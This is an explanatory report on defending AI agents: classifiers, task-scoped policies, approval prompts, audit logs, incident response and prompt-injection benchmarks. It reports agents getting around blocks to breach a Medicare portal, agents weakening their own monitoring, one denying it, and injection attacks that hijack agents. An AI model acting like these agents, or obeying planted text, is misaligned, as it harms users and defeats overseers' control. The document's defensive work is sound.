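3. The planner receives the critic's feedback and makes a new plan, perhaps returning to the search for ricotta.
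4. If the critic keeps rejecting its proposals, the planner can hand control back to the user.

The same comment could make the agent add twelve bottles of truffle oil. The quantity might look odd, but the critic isn't given the recipe, so it can't check whether truffle oil belongs in it. It has to either approve any plausible food or question ingredients that the recipe does include. It has the same difficulty with most outcome manipulation, because without the reviews, buying the wrong headphones looks just like buying the right ones. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context and argues that its job is also simpler, but he gives no error rate.

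Chrome also runs a classifier that checks every page for indirect prompt injection while the planner is working. If the classifier flags content as deliberately targeting the model, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. The classifier takes the hostile text as input, so an attacker can try to write text it won't recognise.

### A check that can see the page

In Claude in Chrome, a classifier compares each action, such as opening a site or entering text, with the user's original request and blocks the action if it doesn't match. Claude Code's auto mode uses the same mechanism, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* adds that the check in Chrome has access to the latest screenshot.

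The coding version receives less information. It gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the results because they may contain injected text, and the explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier was worse at detecting overreach. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

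There is more reason to look at the page when checking browser actions, since a click may mean nothing without it. The screenshot can show that the agent is about to buy a $2,000 pair of headphones when the user set a limit of $200. But it can also expose the classifier to the seller's text, including any instructions in it, which Chrome's critic avoids. Anthropic has published no test that isolates the effect of the screenshot, so nobody outside the company can say whether the check works better with the screenshot or without it.

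Claude in Chrome also uses classifiers, called probes, to scan page content before the agent acts on it. When a probe finds a likely attack, it warns the agent to treat the content with suspicion. Unlike Chrome's page classifier, it doesn't block anything itself.

Users can turn off the action check. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: the user approves each action, the classifier does, or nothing checks the agent's actions automatically. The classifier mode is the default in the newer side panel.

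### The Cognitive Firewall

Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, combine both kinds of check in a design for browser agents. It has three stages:

1. A component in the browser looks for text that a person couldn't see, such as transparent or tiny lettering, and stops the task if it finds any.
2. A model in the cloud examines the remaining text for attempts at manipulation and writes a plan.
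3. Ordinary software in the browser blocks any request to a site outside the task's list. It also blocks requests of the wrong type, so a task that only involves reading can't delete anything.

Lan and Kaul of eBay tested it on 1,000 samples. Roughly 680 were attacks, and the rest were harmless tasks.

| Stages switched on | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| First | 86.9% |
| First and second | 39.2% |
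| All three | 0.88% |

The last figure represents six attacks. The first row is 100% because Lan and Kaul counted every attack as a success unless a stage stopped it, whereas a real agent would ignore some attacks. They also say that their samples aren't meant to match real attacks. The results are more useful for comparing the stages. The fixed rules at the end stopped most of the attacks that the other two had missed. The full system also blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks.

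In a further test, two of 300 attacks designed to get around the defences succeeded. Both hid harmful instructions in polite business language, which led the system to classify the task as one that permits changes. The third stage then worked as intended but enforced the wrong rule. Choosing the task's permissions from the user's request alone, as Conseca does, would prevent hidden instructions from influencing them.

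### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

The six attacks that passed all three stages used prompts that looked harmless individually but did damage in a particular order. A check that examines one action at a time tends to miss such attacks.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the problem is how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

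To catch such cases, the check needs a record of what has already happened. Two rules for the examples in earlier sections show how this works.

**Cumulative spending.** The payment system allows a payment only if it keeps the invoice agent's total for the past 24 hours at or below $10,000. Three payments of $4,900 would each pass the $5,000 limit, but this rule blocks the third because it would bring the total to $14,700. All copies of the agent have to share one total, and the system has to reserve the money when it checks the payment. Otherwise, two payments submitted at the same moment could both pass even if together they push the total over $10,000.

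Once an agent has read a customer's record, it may send messages outside the company only to that customer, unless a person approves. Dana's agent could read Ana's record and email Ana. If it had also read another customer's record, the email to Ana would need approval, even if it contained nothing from that record. The rule can therefore hold up harmless emails, the same problem that occurs when labels spread too far, but it is easy to state and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

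*LEANGUARD* (2026) provides a language for writing such rules. A rule can require that something happened at the previous relevant step, that it happened at least once before, or that a condition has held ever since some earlier event. Machine-checked proofs show that the software evaluates these rules correctly for every possible history, but they don't cover whether the rules themselves are the right ones.

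In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write rules over sequences of actions for each task. The team includes both of Conseca's creators, who had left such rules to future work. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the policy makes the agent list the transactions first. The agent can then pay only a sender on that list, and only an amount that appears there. As with Conseca, the model that writes the policy never sees outside content.

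To test this, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy left any way to carry out each attack. The policy ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon. These results are more convincing than those from a test with fixed attack texts because they don't depend on how well the attacker writes. However, the policy still allowed many attacks on the longer tasks.

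General rules not adapted to the task do much worse. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five such rules to recorded AgentDojo runs, including one that required approval before any payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in the banking tasks. Many of these false alarms occurred because the recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged almost any risky type of action.

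An attacker can also tamper with the run's history. If a rule accepts any payee that appeared earlier in the run, an attacker can satisfy it by sending an email that mentions their account. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line defeated a simple check on where data came from in 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the data to the specific lookup that produced it prevented this.

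Hossain and colleagues instead record which sources went into each file. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it, so `report.csv` still counts as containing invoice rows after the agent renames it. If the record is incomplete, their system returns "unknown" and blocks the action. In tests with two small models, this cut harmful outcomes from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When part of the record was missing, the share of legitimate runs completed fell to 76.7%.

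### How quickly approvals run out

Any of these checks can pass a doubtful action to a person, but people have limited attention. Suppose a task takes 40 harmless actions and a check wrongly stops 5% of such actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless interruption is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and the average task has two interruptions. At 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for its classifier, the chance falls to about 15%.

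In practice, errors tend to cluster. A check that misjudges one kind of button will stop the agent every time it encounters one, so some tasks will have many false stops and others none. A false stop also doesn't have to interrupt anyone. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue, and the user is involved after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because they refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers weren't working on their own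 projects, where they might have taken more care, and Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default.

The habit isn't limited to programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action accepted 40.3% of these unrequested actions.

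Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. Yan recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than a fully randomized one. It still suggests that asking people to write their own rules may only postpone the decision.

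Past approvals are a poor guide to what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines, which matters for any system that learns permissions from a user's earlier choices. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and finds, in a mathematical model, that sending the reviewer more actions can make the outcome less safe.

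Asking people about larger decisions, rather than each action, may help them pay attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap doesn't reflect attention alone, since a plan offers more to disagree with. But reviewing one plan is much less work than reviewing forty clicks.

### Actions that should always stop

An agent should stop before a consequential action unless a person has already made that particular decision. The invoice agent doesn't need to ask about each invoice, because someone has approved them. It should always stop before:

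- signing a contract or starting or renewing a subscription
- paying a new recipient or a changed bank account, or exceeding a spending limit
- deleting anything permanently
- sending a message to a large group, or sending sensitive data outside the company
- changing permissions, passwords or security settings

Current products cover parts of this list. Berschadski says that Chrome's agent stops before it finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass email. Parker distinguishes between stops that Chrome can guarantee and stops it attempts. The agent needs confirmation before it opens banking and medical sites on a fixed list or signs in with a saved password. It "will try to pause" before purchases and messages, which is weaker because software first has to recognise what the click will do.

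Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases or permanent deletions in any mode, and requires explicit permission before it changes permission settings or enters potentially sensitive information. Anthropic also prohibits it from following instructions from emails or web content. No fixed rule could enforce that last prohibition, because such a rule would completely solve prompt injection, so at least some of the prohibitions must depend on the model's behaviour.

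Some actions shouldn't reach an approval prompt. Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command themselves. On sensitive sites, a person can supervise the agent continuously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "watch mode" of this kind in OpenAI's agent Operator, for sites such as email.

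### What the prompt must show

A confirmation prompt does not protect the user if an attacker can influence its wording. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a page with a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers $5,000 to a thief. An ordinary prompt repeats the label, so the user authorizes the transfer while believing that the agent will only save a draft.

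Their alternative reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the browser is about to submit. It displays them in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter them, and makes "Deny" the default. Just before sending the request, the browser compares it with what the user approved and cancels it if the recipient or amount has changed.

On a benchmark of 24 scenarios, this reduced the attack success rate from 68–100%, depending on the model, to 0%. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. A program stood in for the user, so the test shows that the card gives a careful reader the right information, but not how many people would read it carefully.

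The details of one action aren't always enough, as the auditor example shows. Hossain and colleagues add the user's original instruction, word for word, and a sentence on how earlier steps led to this one, with links to the evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action. For the subscription renewal, a prompt that combines these ideas might contain the following:

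| What to show | In this case | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | "Pay this month's approved invoices" | The harness's record of the user's message |
| Exact action | Renew the signing service for 12 months | The request about to leave the browser |
| Recipient and amount | The signing service, $1,200 | The same request |
| Relevant history | No approved invoice matches this payment | The purchasing system |
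| Whether it can be undone | Not after the renewal date | The contract terms on file |

None of this comes from the agent's own description of what it is doing.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four prompts and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact inputs reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the original instruction and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. People who saw the same facts arranged around the action's consequence approved 24.2%, although this last drop is small enough to be due to chance. This group also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than the group that saw the short description, and took 33 seconds per decision instead of 16. An agent that asked about all 40 of its actions this way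 would take up more than 20 minutes of someone's time.

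## Recording what the agent did and stopping it when something goes wrong

Some harmful actions will get past both the automatic checks and the people who approve requests. The company then has to find out what the agent did, on whose behalf, and whether the harm is still going on. To do that, it needs records its systems made at the time.

### What to record for each action

OpenAI's enterprise guide lists minimum requirements for each record of an agent's activity. The record should identify who started the task, which agent ran and what the task was. It should include the tool, the destination, the policy that applied and the relevant context, with sensitive content reduced or removed, along with the enforcement decision, any approval, the result and the material effect. It should also connect to the company's existing security logs.

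For the invoice agent, the records of the paper supplier's payment and the attempted renewal might look like this:

| Field | Completed payment | Blocked payment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 June, 10:14:07 | 2 June, 10:31:52 |
| Started by | Nadia in accounts | Nadia in accounts |
| Agent | Invoice agent, copy 3 | Invoice agent, copy 3 |
| Task | `T-2041`, pay this month's approved invoices | `T-2041`, pay this month's approved invoices |
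| Context | Invoice 5518 in the purchasing system | Reminder email, by message number only |
| Tool and destination | Payment tool, supplier's account on file | Payment tool, signing service's account on file |
| Proposed action | Pay $840 | Pay $1,200 |
| Policy decision | Allowed under policy version 12 | Refused under policy version 12, because no approved invoice matches |
| Approval | Leon approved the invoice on 29 May | None |
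| Result | Payment system accepted the request | Gateway did not forward the request |
| Actual effect | Bank confirms that $840 left the account | Bank shows no payment, and the subscription is still about to lapse |

The result and the effect need separate fields because they can differ. A payment tool may report success when the bank has only queued the payment, and the bank may reject it an hour later. The value in the effect field should therefore come from the system where the effect happened.

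A blocked action needs the same check. The refusal shows only that the payment tool didn't send the money. The agent could still renew the subscription by clicking "Renew" on the vendor's website, so the second record includes the state of both the subscription and the bank account.

The policy version matters because rules can change during a task, as they do in Progent. An investigator who has only the current rules can't tell whether the gateway made a mistake or correctly enforced an earlier rule.

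### What each source can show

Suppose the paper supplier reports that it received the $840 twice. The company's gateway logged two payment requests, 40 seconds apart, from copy 3 and allowed both. These entries show what the agent attempted, but someone who had taken over the agent's machine could have left the same ones.

The device's records make that unlikely. They show that the harness crashed and restarted between the two requests, that nobody had altered its software, and that no unfamiliar program was running. The harness's records suggest that the planner proposed the payment again because the history sent to the model after the restart no longer included the first payment. The bank confirms that both payments went through.

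The cause was therefore a software fault, not theft. The company's purchasing system marked the invoice as paid only after the bank confirmed the payment, so the second request still passed the check for unpaid invoices. Marking the invoice as pending when the first request arrived would have prevented this.

OpenAI divides the evidence in much the same way, between the gateway, the device and the harness. The harness's evidence about why the agent acted is the least certain, because its records can show exactly what the model received and produced, but not which part of a long context led to a particular action.

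A company may not have all of these records. If a vendor runs the harness on its own servers, the company may see only the requests that reach its systems. The guide advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply, which is better done before an incident.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent's account of what happened can be wrong even when the agent isn't being deceptive. In the double payment, the restarted agent would report that it had paid the invoice once, because its history contains only one payment. Asking the agent is still quick, and the answer may point investigators in the right direction.

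An agent's explanation of its actions is less reliable after it has read hostile text, because the text that caused an action can also shape the explanation. For example, the agent might state that Nadia asked for the renewal. The harness's copy of Nadia's message would show whether she did, provided the agent can't edit that copy.

An agent can also interfere with the monitoring. According to ABC News (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it.

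The agent shouldn't have credentials for the log, the policy, the alert settings or the stop switch. The gateway can write its own records, but a harness on the same machine as a coding agent is more exposed, because the agent may be able to change local files. Immediately sending each record to another machine leaves the agent little time to alter it.

A hash chain makes later changes to the records detectable. Let H be a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and let rₙ be the nth record. The system stores hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ), where ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. If somebody alters record 50, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. They could recalculate all of these fingerprints, so the company has to keep a copy of a recent one somewhere they can't reach. The chain can't detect a record that was already false when it was written.

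The company also has to decide what happens when logging fails. The gateway could refuse every consequential action until it can write records again. That seems right for payments, even though a full disk would then stop the invoice run. Such a rule would probably cause more trouble than it prevents for an agent that only reads public pages.

### Work logs and traces

The log a user sees serves a different purpose from the one an investigator needs. Parker's illustration of Chrome's work log shows a panel titled "T-shirt shopping" that lists the agent's searches and what it added to the cart. The agent stops at the payment page, and the panel offers a button for taking over the task. A shopper can follow this without knowing about tools or policies.

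A live log of the agent's actions works as a safeguard only while somebody is watching it, and people delegate errands partly so that they don't have to watch. Users can rely on a line such as "Added one T-shirt" much more if the software generates it from the action the browser carried out than if the model writes it as a summary.

Investigators need more detail, in a format that different programs can read. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines widely used formats for recording what software does. A trace records one piece of work from start to finish as a set of spans, one for each operation. Each span has start and end times, named fields and usually a link to the span that triggered it. For the invoice agent, the task could be the top span, with a span beneath it for every call to the model or a tool.

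OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give standard names to agent operations, such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and to fields, such as `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.tool.name`. The conventions were still marked as in development in 2025, so a company that builds on them should expect some names to change.

Developers mostly use traces to find slow or faulty operations, so a company that wants to use a trace in this format as an audit record will probably have to add its own fields for the policy decision, the approver and the confirmed effect. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample of one trace in ten can give a good estimate of average delays, but it will probably omit the trace of any given fraudulent payment, so the system needs a setting that keeps every record of consequential actions.

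### Linking records across systems

An investigation often starts from the effect and works backwards. Suppose an auditor asks who authorised the $840 payment. The bank's reference number leads to the payment request at the gateway. That request contains the ID of a task token, which the identity system issued after Nadia signed in. The token identifies task `T-2041`, and the trace for that task records the steps that led to the payment.

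Records from two systems can be linked only if both contain the same identifier. Inside the company, services can pass a trace's identifier to one another in a standard header called `traceparent`. The browser needs a similar arrangement so that the work log entry for a click has the same identifier as the web request the click caused.

The chain of records usually breaks at an outside website, which has no reason to store the company's identifier. If the agent used Nadia's login, the site's records show only Nadia. Investigators then have to match the company's entries to the site's by account, time and amount. This is often good enough for a single payment of an unusual amount, but it is much less reliable when three copies of the agent make similar purchases within a few seconds and the two systems' clocks disagree.

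### The privacy cost of keeping everything

Storing every prompt and screenshot can help a team explain an incident, but it also copies data from every system the agents use into the log, often with weaker access rules than the original systems. The refund agent's records would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, along with anything else on the screen, and a 40-step task could produce 40 screenshots. A thief could steal this data from the log without hijacking an agent.

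OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decision details needed to review an action, and minimising or protecting the content. For the blocked payment, for example, the record contains the reminder email's message number, and the email itself stays in the mail system, where the usual access and deletion rules apply. OpenTelemetry's conventions similarly leave out prompts and replies unless the developer opts in.

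References work less well for web pages, because the owner can change or delete the page. A fingerprint of the page would let investigators confirm that a copy is genuine, but they can't reconstruct the page from it. Fingerprints also don't reliably hide short values such as phone numbers, because anyone with the fingerprint can calculate the fingerprints of all possible numbers and find the match.

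A reasonable compromise is to keep the decision details for a long time and the content for a short time, encrypting the content and requiring a second person's approval to open it. It is hard to choose how long to keep the content. If a company deletes screenshots after 30 days and discovers an incident 50 days after it happened, it will know what the agent did but may never learn which content led to it.

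Stored content can also endanger the investigators' tools. OpenAI suggests using agents to help reconstruct what happened, but warns that evaluating the evidence can leak data. An investigating agent that reads a stored web page will read any hostile instructions on it, so it should have read-only access and no way to send data out.

### Stop, contain, recover, learn

OpenAI defines an incident as a failure or misuse that causes an unauthorised effect or plausibly could, so even a blocked payment can count. Severity depends on what changed, what is still active and whether other deployments have the same weakness.

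A single blocked action can usually wait for a routine review. Agents often run into rules while doing harmless work, and treating every blocked action as an emergency would overwhelm the people who respond. But if an agent is blocked and then tries to get the same effect another way, someone should look into it immediately, because the next route it tries may not have a check.

Suppose the invoice agent renewed the signing service through the vendor's website, which charged the company's card $1,200. The guide's response plan has four stages.

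Responders first stop the task and separately revoke the agent's access, since a token may still work after the agent that obtained it has stopped. If one copy of an invoice agent misbehaves, they should halt only that copy, unless the others are doing the same thing. The system should also record the outcome of any step already under way, because if the harness quits after sending a payment but before recording it, the next run may pay the invoice again.

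Responders contain the problem by removing the narrowest capability that allowed it, which here means blocking the renewal request on the signing service's site for all copies of the agent. They also check whether any data left the company. OpenAI would let software take containment steps automatically only if the steps have clear limits and people have approved them in advance. People should decide what to do about serious or ambiguous incidents. For example, software could safely suspend one agent's access to the payment tool, but it shouldn't cancel the company's contracts.

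How to recover depends on what the agent did. Someone can correct a wrong entry in the purchasing system, but undoing a signed contract requires the vendor's agreement, and an email that disclosed a customer's record can't be recalled. If hostile text reached the agent's memory, responders have to remove it there too, or the agent may start its next task with the same instructions.

The last stage is to change the policy or the tests so that the same failure doesn't recur. The company adds the website renewal to its test cases and checks whether other vendors have a similar button. If the software runs on many people's machines, the fix also has to reach those machines, and Parker notes that Chrome's automatic updates let Google deliver fixes very quickly.

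Before an incident, the company should write down who responds, how they stop the agent and what must be true before it runs again. OpenAI recommends running two drills before giving agents broad autonomy, one for a compromised capability and one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's research team had been using an internal model to research public spending on medicine (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The agent was repeatedly blocked, found a way around the blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server.

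Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

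| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and informs the national cyber agency | 88 |
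| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister announces it | 97 |

The breach took up to 54 days to detect. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Enough evidence had survived to identify the breach, but nobody had acted on it in June. Information Age's timeline lists no earlier discovery by Services Australia. The portal's operator could at best have seen strange requests from an unknown visitor, while OpenAI had records linking those requests to an agent and a task.

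The agent was refused and then looked for another route, a pattern that deserves an immediate alert. At OpenAI's scale, however, even a very good alert would be hard to use. With a billion runs and a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, people would have 100,000 false alarms to examine. At ten minutes each, that is about eight years of work for one person. An enforced limit on the sites a research agent can reach works without anyone reading an alert.

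After documenting the breach, OpenAI took at least another 29 days to send its email. This delay is harder to excuse, since OpenAI already knew which organisation it had to tell. The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. That inbox was supposed to be checked daily, but almost 36 hours passed before anyone checked it.

The wording may have slowed the response further. The email was about a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia's security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". Staff spent the following days confirming that the flaw was real. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker might use, but an agent had already used this one to write to the server. The email included this, but it might have reached senior people sooner if it had started with what the agent had done.

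The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, later found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise a novel incident like this one. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they didn't consider the wider implications early enough.

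The review recommends that Australia consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, covering both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backs all 18 of the review's recommendations. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the plans include a new AI safety regulator and independent checks of frontier models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that, for now, companies decide how, when and what to report.

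The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of discovering the breach, Services Australia would have heard by about 15 August instead of 10 September, but that would still have been eight weeks after the agent got in. If the deadline started at the breach itself, companies would be penalized for not reporting incidents they hadn't yet found, which might encourage them to monitor better or to avoid looking. Regulators could avoid some of these problems by also requiring developers to review their agents' records at fixed intervals and treating a late review as a violation.

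## Testing the design and reading the attack figures

A company can attack a copy of its own agent to find many weaknesses before they cause an incident. Vendors run similar tests and publish the results, which can help a company choose a product. In either case, a low attack success rate may reflect weak test attacks rather than a strong defence.

### A test procedure

For the invoice agent, a test could go like this:

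1. List the effects that must never happen, such as money reaching an account that isn't in the vendor records, a new contract, or vendors' bank details leaving the company.
2. Copy the agent's systems, fill them with fake money and fake records, and choose a set of ordinary tasks for the agent to complete there.
3. Plant hostile content wherever an outsider can write, including attached invoices, reminder emails and pages on vendors' websites.
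4. Let the attacker see what the agent did, revise the content and try again, up to a stated number of attempts.
5. Replace the planner with a script that attempts each forbidden effect directly, as ceLLMate's developers did.
6. Count the forbidden effects that occurred, and record the tasks completed, the needless stops, the delay and the cost.

The adaptive attacker shows how often the model gives in, and the script shows whether the enforced limits hold once it has.

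Testers also have to confirm that the agent read the planted content, since an agent that gets lost before it opens the hostile email will look secure. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, the older model Opus 4.5 encountered fewer attacks because of how it behaved, but a larger share of those attacks succeeded than for any other model tested.

OpenAI has automated the fourth step for its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. The attacker drafts hostile content and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions of an agent that reads it. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version. In one case, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email in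 the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the CEO instead.

A company that rents its model usually can't see the model's full reasoning. It can still give its testers the harness's records and a copy of the policy, which is more than most outside attackers would have.

The sixth step combines several measurements because an improvement in one can hide a loss in another. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new safeguards for its browser products raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic as the old ones and caused less delay. In a test with Opus 4.6, at least one attack got past the new safeguards in 3 of 389 scenarios, compared with 1 of 389 for the old ones. That difference could easily be chance, and many users would accept it in exchange for so many fewer interruptions, but the attack figures alone are not enough to make that judgement.

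Testers should record the exact configuration of every run. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that the models' reasoning had been switched on during some runs that Gray Swan had labelled "without thinking".

### What WASP and the Gray Swan benchmark contain

Public benchmarks save a company the work of writing its own attacks, but each covers only some of the risks.

WASP has 84 scenarios, 48 on a copy of GitLab and 36 on a forum. In each, the user asks for a small task, such as commenting on an issue, and the planted text contains instructions to do something else, such as deleting a project. WASP separately measures how often the agent starts to follow the planted text and how often the attack succeeds. This is useful because the two rates can differ greatly, as they did for the unprotected agents in the tests of Baya.

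WASP's attack texts are fixed, and many no longer work on recent models, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a new defence works. The benchmark also doesn't include a bank, a shop or an email account. It tests control-flow hijacking but not outcome manipulation.

Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs public competitions in which people attack leading models. It built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with several AI developers and government AI-testing bodies in Britain and the United States. The benchmark reuses competition attacks that worked against more than one model. The version in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, the benchmark had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attacks are designed to make agents do irreversible harm, such as stealing private data or moving money, while coding, using tools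 or operating a computer through its screen. Scores give the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

Browsing isn't one of the benchmark's three categories. Competition participants adapted their attacks to the models they faced, but the benchmark replays those attacks unchanged, so it doesn't test a new model against an attacker who has studied it. The benchmark also uses attacks that work on several models, which leaves out any that exploit a weakness in just one.

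Comparisons between companies need some caution. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. If they did, Claude's lead is larger than it looks. Models that took part in the competitions also tend to score worse because people tailored attacks to them, and Anthropic now leaves those models out of its reports.

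### Anthropic's browser figures

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for browser agents. VentureBeat compared vendors' disclosures in February 2026 and found that OpenAI had published only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, while Google had published only relative improvements for Gemini 3.

Anthropic's figures come from *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), an Anthropic post from November 2025, and three system cards from 2026. The percentages are shares of individual attempts, except in the first row, where they are shares of test cases.

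| Date | Test | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.6 | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
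| July 2026 | The same 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| September 2026 | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |

The figures in the fourth column come from different tests, so their fall to almost zero by February 2026 and sharp rise afterwards don't show a trend in Claude's resistance to attack. Newer models had reached 0% on the original evaluation even without safeguards, so Anthropic retired it and switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack a system so that its owner can fix it. The scenarios, number of attempts and counting method also changed between tests.

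Comparisons within one test are much more reliable. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same 129 scenarios, so the fall from 31.5% to 3.70% is good evidence of a more robust model. However, auto mode's safeguards, its probes and action classifier, helped even more, reducing the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. The zero for Opus 5 is therefore a result for the whole product rather than the model alone.

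The attacks may also have been better suited to some models than others. Anthropic says the attacks in the September test were developed against Opus 4.7 and that it then reused them on later models. If the July attacks had the same origin, they were probably better suited to Opus 4.8, the version after 4.7, than to Opus 5.

The September results also show why testers need to examine the product people will use. When a classifier detects possible cyber or biology risks, Fable 5.1 routes the request to an older model. Of the 29 attempts that succeeded without safeguards, 21 occurred in sessions that had switched to an older model.

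### Press figures that seem to conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement in press reports arises because the figures count different things. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives both 0% and 3.7% for Opus 5, and the system card confirms both. The 0% result is with auto mode, and the 3.7% result is without safeguards. Anthropic's launch page for Claude in Chrome gives 3.8%, probably because that figure counts only attacks that reached the model.

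The 3.7% is also a share of attempts. At least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 8.5%, which is the more relevant figure for a company worried about a persistent attacker.

The figures for Opus 4.5 differ far more. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers succeeded 63% of the time within 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Opus 4.6 system card later gave 16.5% for the same number of attempts. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected grading errors in the meantime, which probably explains much of the gap, since the model itself hadn't become any safer.

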